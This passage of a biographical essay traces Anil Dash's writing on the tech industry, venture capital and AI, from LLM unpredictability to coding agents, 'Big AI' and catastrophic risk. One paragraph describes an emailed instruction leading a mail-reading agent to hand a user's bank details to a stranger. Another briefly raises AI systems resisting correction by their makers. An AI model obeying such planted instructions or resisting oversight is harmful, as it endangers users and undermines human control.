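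Schiffer's criticism fits Dash's explanation, because a service falls behind its rivals when its owner doesn't spend enough on keeping it up to date, and Fastly had promised to strengthen the platform. But Pirijan's explanation covers more of the history. Fog Creek, the investors and Fastly each in turn paid for apps that most users expected to run for free. Even some devoted users weren't paying customers. In *End of Glitch hosting*, stegriff recalled that the company had given him the paid plan for free. Another user, lmorchard, paid for a while out of goodwill, but kept running into the platform's limits and moved his projects elsewhere.

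### Leaving Fastly

On 11 June 2025, less than three weeks after the notice to Glitch's users, Dash announced in *It's Time for Something New* (2025) that he was leaving after nine years at Fog Creek, Glitch and Fastly. He did not give a reason or mention the closure. He planned to rest first, and asked readers what he should work on next. His own suggestions included building technology the industry had neglected and helping artists and writers own their work. Many people had told him to get back to writing more.

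He is now principal and co-founder of antitech, which his Rosenfeld Media biography describes as a firm that helps organisations thrive by building "good, thoughtful technology". This sounds closer to his consulting work at Activate than to running a software company.

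## Writing on the technology industry and AI

Dash criticised technology companies for years before he wrote much about AI. "The Web We Lost" was mainly about what social networks had taken from their users. From 2016 he wrote about what the industry was doing to everyone else, and he later made most of the same complaints about AI.

### Humane tech and the new robber barons

In March 2016, in one of a series of essays on "humane tech", Dash warned that technology leaders could face a backlash like the one against the oil and steel barons, whom people had admired as inventors and employers until their abuses provoked it. That October, in *How do we reform tech?*, Dash (2016) gave three reasons for resentment of the industry: technology companies shut out women and people of colour, start-ups were making other people's jobs less secure, and popular products helped governments and advertisers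 watch the public.

He doubted that the usual remedies would work. New laws would come late because few politicians understood the technology. Boycotts would hurt users more than companies, because leaving Facebook might mean missing photos of the grandchildren, which is harder than giving up a brand of tuna. The people the industry treated worst often needed its products to find work. He wanted loose networks of activists, including employees of the big companies, to draft model laws and go to court. The following January he spoke on the radio show On Being about the industry's effect on families, as he noted in *On Being and Tech's Moral Reckoning* (2017).

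In *The new robber barons aren't ready for the fight* (November 2026), Dash quoted his old warnings and said he took no pleasure in being right. He had hoped the industry would reform before the backlash came, and wrote that he had "failed" in this. He now expected the anger to become extreme. He pointed out that the original robber barons had paid for libraries and museums only after years of bombings and assassination attempts.

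Dash was right about the anger. The technology writer Om Malik also warned in late 2016 that Silicon Valley would be an even bigger villain by 2020, as Griffith reported in *Is the Tech Industry Doomed To Be Hated?* (2016). But Dash had also called a backlash the biggest threat to the industry's growth, and the largest technology companies are far richer now than they were then. So far, people have come to dislike these companies but still use their products.

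Dash blames investors for much of this. In three posts in September 2026, he used the name "Cancer Capital" for the handful of venture firms that each manage tens of billions of dollars. A firm that charges 2% a year on $50 billion collects $1 billion a year whether or not its companies succeed. He accused such firms of backing direct competitors and sharing founders' confidential plans. Dash knows how these deals work because he raised $30 million for Glitch. But his most serious accusation, that firms fund copies of ideas they have turned down, relies on the accounts of founders he did not name.

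### "Unreasonable" AI

Most of Dash's writing on AI concerns large language models (LLMs), systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text and code, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. About six months after ChatGPT came out, Dash (2023) objected in *Today's AI is unreasonable* that nobody could reason about how these systems would behave.

Dash thought it reckless to rebuild whole industries on a system that gives a different output each time for the same input. Engineers build on other people's software, so they need to know what it will do. To fix a bug, a programmer first reproduces it, then changes one thing at a time until it stops. If the output varies anyway, she can't tell whether she has fixed the bug or got a luckier answer.

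Dash wrote that the answers changed for "unknown and unknowable reasons", which is too strong. An LLM produces text a word or part of a word at a time, and the software usually picks each one at random from the likely candidates. Operators can switch off most of this randomness. It is much harder to predict how a model will handle a new request, or how much a small change of wording will matter. Engineers could not do this reliably in 2023 and still can't in late 2026.

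But Dash also called the output "bullshit" that was right only by accident, which is hard to defend now. Coding agents, which are LLMs that do programming jobs on their own, often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they couldn't do that by accident. He was also wrong that people could make no falsifiable claims about such systems. Anyone can give a model 100 problems with known answers and count how many it gets right.

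Programmers don't have to predict what code a model will write if they can check it afterwards. Unpredictability therefore makes checking more important. In *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast*, Willison named testing as the new bottleneck in software. Dash's objection still holds where checking is difficult or a mistake can't be undone.

In *Today's AI is unreasonable*, the web developer Bjarnason (2024) agreed with the essay about AI, though he still distrusted Dash's judgement because of a thread describing web3, a proposed new web built on blockchains, as "too big to fail".

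### "Good" AI and the majority view

By 2025 Dash had moved from what was wrong with AI to what he would accept. Dash (2025), in *What Would “Good” AI Look Like?*, listed six qualities:

- **Consent:** creators agree to the use of their work in training, and share in any revenue if the terms provide for it.
- **No hallucinations:** the system does not make things up, or at least labels doubtful statements.
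- **Sustainability:** its makers disclose how much energy it uses, and encourage people to use ordinary search where that is enough.
- **Open source:** developers can examine more than the "weights", the numbers that training produces.
- **Community leadership:** a cooperative, a university or the contributors themselves might own and run it.
- **Access:** it works for people with different devices and abilities, and lasts after the investors' money runs out.

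Five of these depend mostly on the makers' choices, but good intentions alone do not stop a model from hallucinating. Dash allowed for this by suggesting that good AI might not use an LLM at all.

That October, Dash wrote in *The Majority AI View* (2025) that the most common opinion among people with technical jobs was that LLMs were useful, but that companies exaggerated what the models could do, forced them on everyone and ignored valid criticism. He said workers kept quiet because they feared for their careers. He blamed "Big AI", his name for the few large companies that dominate commercial AI.

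His evidence was that "virtually 100% of tech experts I talk to" felt this way, but people who confide in a well-known critic of the industry are not a random sample. Stack Overflow, on whose board he had sat, surveyed about 49,000 developers in 2025. About 84% used AI tools or planned to, and 60% viewed them favourably, down from more than 70% in the two previous years. The tools' accuracy was distrusted by 46% and trusted by 33%. Dash was right that many developers use AI despite serious doubts, but he made them sound far more united than they are. The survey figures don't show how many thought companies were forcing the tools on people.

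Dash said these workers wanted people to treat AI as a "normal technology". The phrase comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, and that governments should regulate it accordingly. They meant it partly as a forecast that AI would change the economy over decades and that people would stay in control of it. Dash uses the phrase more narrowly, as advice about choosing tools, which people can accept even if they reject the forecast. In Galaxy Brain's *The AI-Panic Cycle* (2026), he said a normal technology is one that people judge by whether it suits the task, and agreed that email was an example.

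### Coding agents

Dash gave that interview in February 2026 to Charlie Warzel, who hosts the podcast for The Atlantic. Matt Shumer, an AI executive, had just written in a post that his company no longer needed him for technical work, and compared the moment to the weeks before the pandemic lockdowns. The post drew 83 million views in six days.

Dash thought the alarm was partly marketing, but agreed that something had changed. Until about a year earlier, programmers had asked a chatbot for a piece of code and then used or corrected it. Now they could give an agent a list of tasks and tell it to continue until the result worked. Since about November, the agents had succeeded more often than not. Willison also dates the change to November. Dash, who has programmed for 40 years, said that most of what he had seen over the previous several years was "BS", and that this was the first real leap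 in a long time.

He was alarmed by how some people used the agents. OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI agent control a computer, can search a user's email for messages she hasn't answered. To do this it needs access to her account, which may also contain bank details and links for resetting passwords. Because the agent follows instructions in plain English, a stranger could email it and ask for her bank information. The unpredictability that Dash complained about in 2023 becomes more dangerous as the system becomes more capable, because an agent can send her details to a thief, while a chatbot can only give her a bad answer.

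He also had a good explanation for why programmers and artists disagree about AI. Programmers find that it does the drudgery and leaves them the creative part, while writers and illustrators find the opposite. He thought the two groups were starting to agree because technology companies had laid off half a million people since ChatGPT appeared, though he did not say how many of those layoffs AI had caused. He complained that AI companies sold their products to employers as a way to cut staff or to threaten workers into producing more.

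In *A Codeless Ecosystem, or hacking beyond vibe coding* (2026), Dash imagined people directing dozens of coding agents without touching the code themselves. The education technologist Downes took the idea further, to a future in which almost nobody writes software any more and people just describe the program they want.

### How Dash wants to beat Big AI

In *Talking through the tech reckoning* (2026), Dash called for a "third option" besides accepting the big companies' products and refusing to use LLMs. He wanted many small, independent models, each built for a purpose and accountable to its users, and compared them to home cooking and neighbourhood restaurants as alternatives to fast food. In June he turned this idea into a plan of action in *How we'll fight the platform war against Big AI* (2026).

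The first step is for people to type their requests into an open-source program instead of ChatGPT's own app, so that a company can't tie them to its model by controlling what they see. The second is for that program to be able to send each request to whichever provider is cheapest or best, so that every provider knows its customers can leave. Dash thought both steps were going well, since businesses already demanded the freedom to switch.

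Next, he said, people should move as much work as possible to free models, which he put about six months behind the best commercial ones. He rated progress as only "okay" because the free tools were still too awkward for most people. Finally, developers should listen to people who are furious about AI and build tools that meet their objections. He expected this to be the hardest part and said most people thought he was crazy to suggest it.

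Some of those tools could be very small. In *Maybe it's time for lots of little indie AIs to take over* (2026), Dash suspected that many communities already had their own, which were unknown because nobody was spending billions to promote them. In *(One) Good AI Is Here* (2026), he named one, CorridorKey, a program for film-makers that separates actors from a green screen. According to daily.dev's summary of the post, also titled *(One) Good AI Is Here*, CorridorKey's creator trained it on artificial data gathered with consent, and users soon got it running on much cheaper hardware.

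CorridorKey shows that a useful AI tool can meet most of Dash's criteria, but it does one narrow job and can't replace a chatbot that answers questions on any subject. The free models that come closest to replacing one don't meet his criteria. The best of them come from Chinese companies, not communities, and the companies generally release the weights without all the training data. Dash's plan to weaken Big AI therefore depends on other large companies continuing to give their models away.

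The first two steps are more promising. ThinkUp failed partly because Facebook and Twitter could cut off its data, and an open program for using AI would also depend on access that companies can withdraw. But several AI companies can answer the same question, so users could switch as long as those companies compete. ThinkUp had no other source for a user's list of Twitter followers.

A six-month gap also matters more at some times than at others. When Dash praised the new coding agents in February 2026, a model six months behind would have predated the advance that impressed him. His estimate implies that the free models should have caught up with that advance by June. People with ordinary tasks may not mind the wait, but a company whose rivals have the newer model probably will.

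Dash became more ambitious during these months. In February he told Warzel that the alternatives could succeed without OpenAI failing, but that their success was not likely. By June he was writing that the big companies could lose.

### Shame, and what his critics say

Many opponents of AI try to make people ashamed of using it. In November 2025, users of Mozilla's Firefox browser overwhelmingly opposed a planned AI feature, and one blogger concluded that nobody wanted it. In *I know you don’t want them to want AI, but…*, Dash (2025) replied that hundreds of millions of people were choosing to use AI, and that critics' only plan for them was "I'll yell at you until you stop using ChatGPT". He wanted Firefox to protect AI users' privacy and give everyone else a button to turn off all the AI features. He recalled that Firefox had won over Internet Explorer users twenty years earlier by blocking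 pop-up advertisements and offering tabs, rather than by insulting them.

In August 2026, Dash argued that shaming people for using AI doesn't work. Many people are embarrassed to be on Facebook, but they stay, and the company makes money from them anyway. A campaign to delete Uber's app frightened the company for a while, until people forgot why they were angry. Investors now plan for some shame, so scolding mainly makes people use AI more quietly. In an interview with Revolution.Social, Dash said that shame no longer worked on the companies either: "Facebook never cared about that."

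Dash admitted, though, that stigma had been "pretty effective" among artists and people who follow the arts. Fans feel betrayed when they discover that AI made something they liked. If shame can keep AI out of some published art, it is useful even if it can't stop the companies. Dash underrates this because he judges every tactic by whether it could defeat Big AI.

Opponents of all AI use make a more basic objection, that no AI can be good. Rushkoff (2026), in *The Internet Felt Like This in 1994*, described campaigns which held that even a single prompt was unethical and that AI would destroy the environment. To these opponents, a friendlier product only makes the technology more respectable. Dash says some of them accuse him of loving "slop", meaning poor AI-generated content. His best answer is that people tried abstaining from social media and it did not work. But that is an argument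 about tactics, and someone who thinks using AI is wrong can accept it and still refuse to use AI. Rushkoff had avoided AI for a long time, but that week he did his first real project with it.

Dash has not avoided Big AI's products himself. In July 2026 he published a free "skill" for users of Claude and similar tools, a text file of instructions that helps an LLM write or review business documents. Its five tests check, among other things, whether the author has considered the audience and whether the document has too much formatting. This fits his view that people who use LLMs anyway should get better results from them. Other companies' models can read the file too, so it doesn't tie users to Claude.

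Other critics share his worries but doubt his account of the cause. Dash (2026) wrote in March that billionaires had begun a "final assault" on the open web, and that its survival would be settled in 2026. Downes (2026), in *Endgame for the Open Web*, had seen evidence of every abuse Dash listed, but thought he was vague about who was responsible, since many of the programs that overload websites while collecting data for AI do not belong to billionaires. Joost, another blogger, argued that publishers were putting their work behind paywalls because open publishing no longer paid. If Joost is right, the open web would still need a source of funding even if the big AI companies were beaten.

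Nobody seems to have published a full reply arguing that Dash underrates AI, though Shumer's post shows what such a reply might argue. Dash's own record offers some support for it, since in less than three years he went from calling LLM output bullshit to calling coding agents a leap forward, because the models had improved. Comparing AI to email suits a tool whose abilities change little from year to year, so it prepares people poorly for AI, which may do things next year that it can't do now.

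### Catastrophic risk

Dash's published objections to AI mostly concern corporate power, jobs, consent and the environment. He also takes some immediate dangers seriously, including chatbots that have told teenagers how to harm themselves. In *Y2K 2.0* (2026), he blamed LLMs for a wave of security flaws, each of which would until recently have been the worst of its year. According to daily.dev's summary of the post, coding agents can find hundreds of times more flaws than earlier tools and combine them in new ways.

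Dash has said much less about whether people could lose control of AI. The worry is that a system more capable than its makers might pursue goals they never intended and stop them from correcting it. He does not seem to have addressed this argument directly. When he called the threat "existential" in March 2026, he meant the threat to the open web.

Dash's comments on warnings about AI are about the people who give them. In 2025 he joked that AGI, or artificial general intelligence, was a strategy for raising money by promising to replace any worker with a short program. On Galaxy Brain, Warzel quoted a safety researcher who had just left Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and written that the world was in peril. Warzel asked why people in the industry became frightened whenever their products improved. Dash replied that the industry's leaders were isolated from reality and competing for attention,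 and that others were promoting themselves, though he thought some of the enthusiasm was sincere. In June, after the Trump administration suspended access to Anthropic's newest model, he wrote that the real risks were impossible to judge because "no one involved is an honest broker". In October he complained of tycoons "boasting about how they're going to cause the end of the world".

Dash has good reason to distrust companies that profit from making their products sound powerful. But their motives don't determine whether the danger is real, and marketing is a weak explanation for why someone would resign over it. The warnings are also reaching far more people. According to Fortune (2026), a post about AI catastrophe by Jacob Coxon passed 100 million views within days in September 2026, while a similar post by someone resigning from OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million. Dash's posts in September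 2026 were about venture capital, the anniversary of the 11 September attacks and Facebook.

Dash wants capable AI to be free and out of the big companies' control, but he has also warned about what it can do to the world's software. If the best models can find security flaws that earlier tools missed, free models will let anyone do the same about six months later, by his estimate. Unlike a model that runs on a company's own servers, one that people have downloaded can't be withdrawn. Free models would help defenders too, especially small organisations that can't afford the commercial ones. Dash does not seem to have explained how he would reconcile his support for free AI with his warning.
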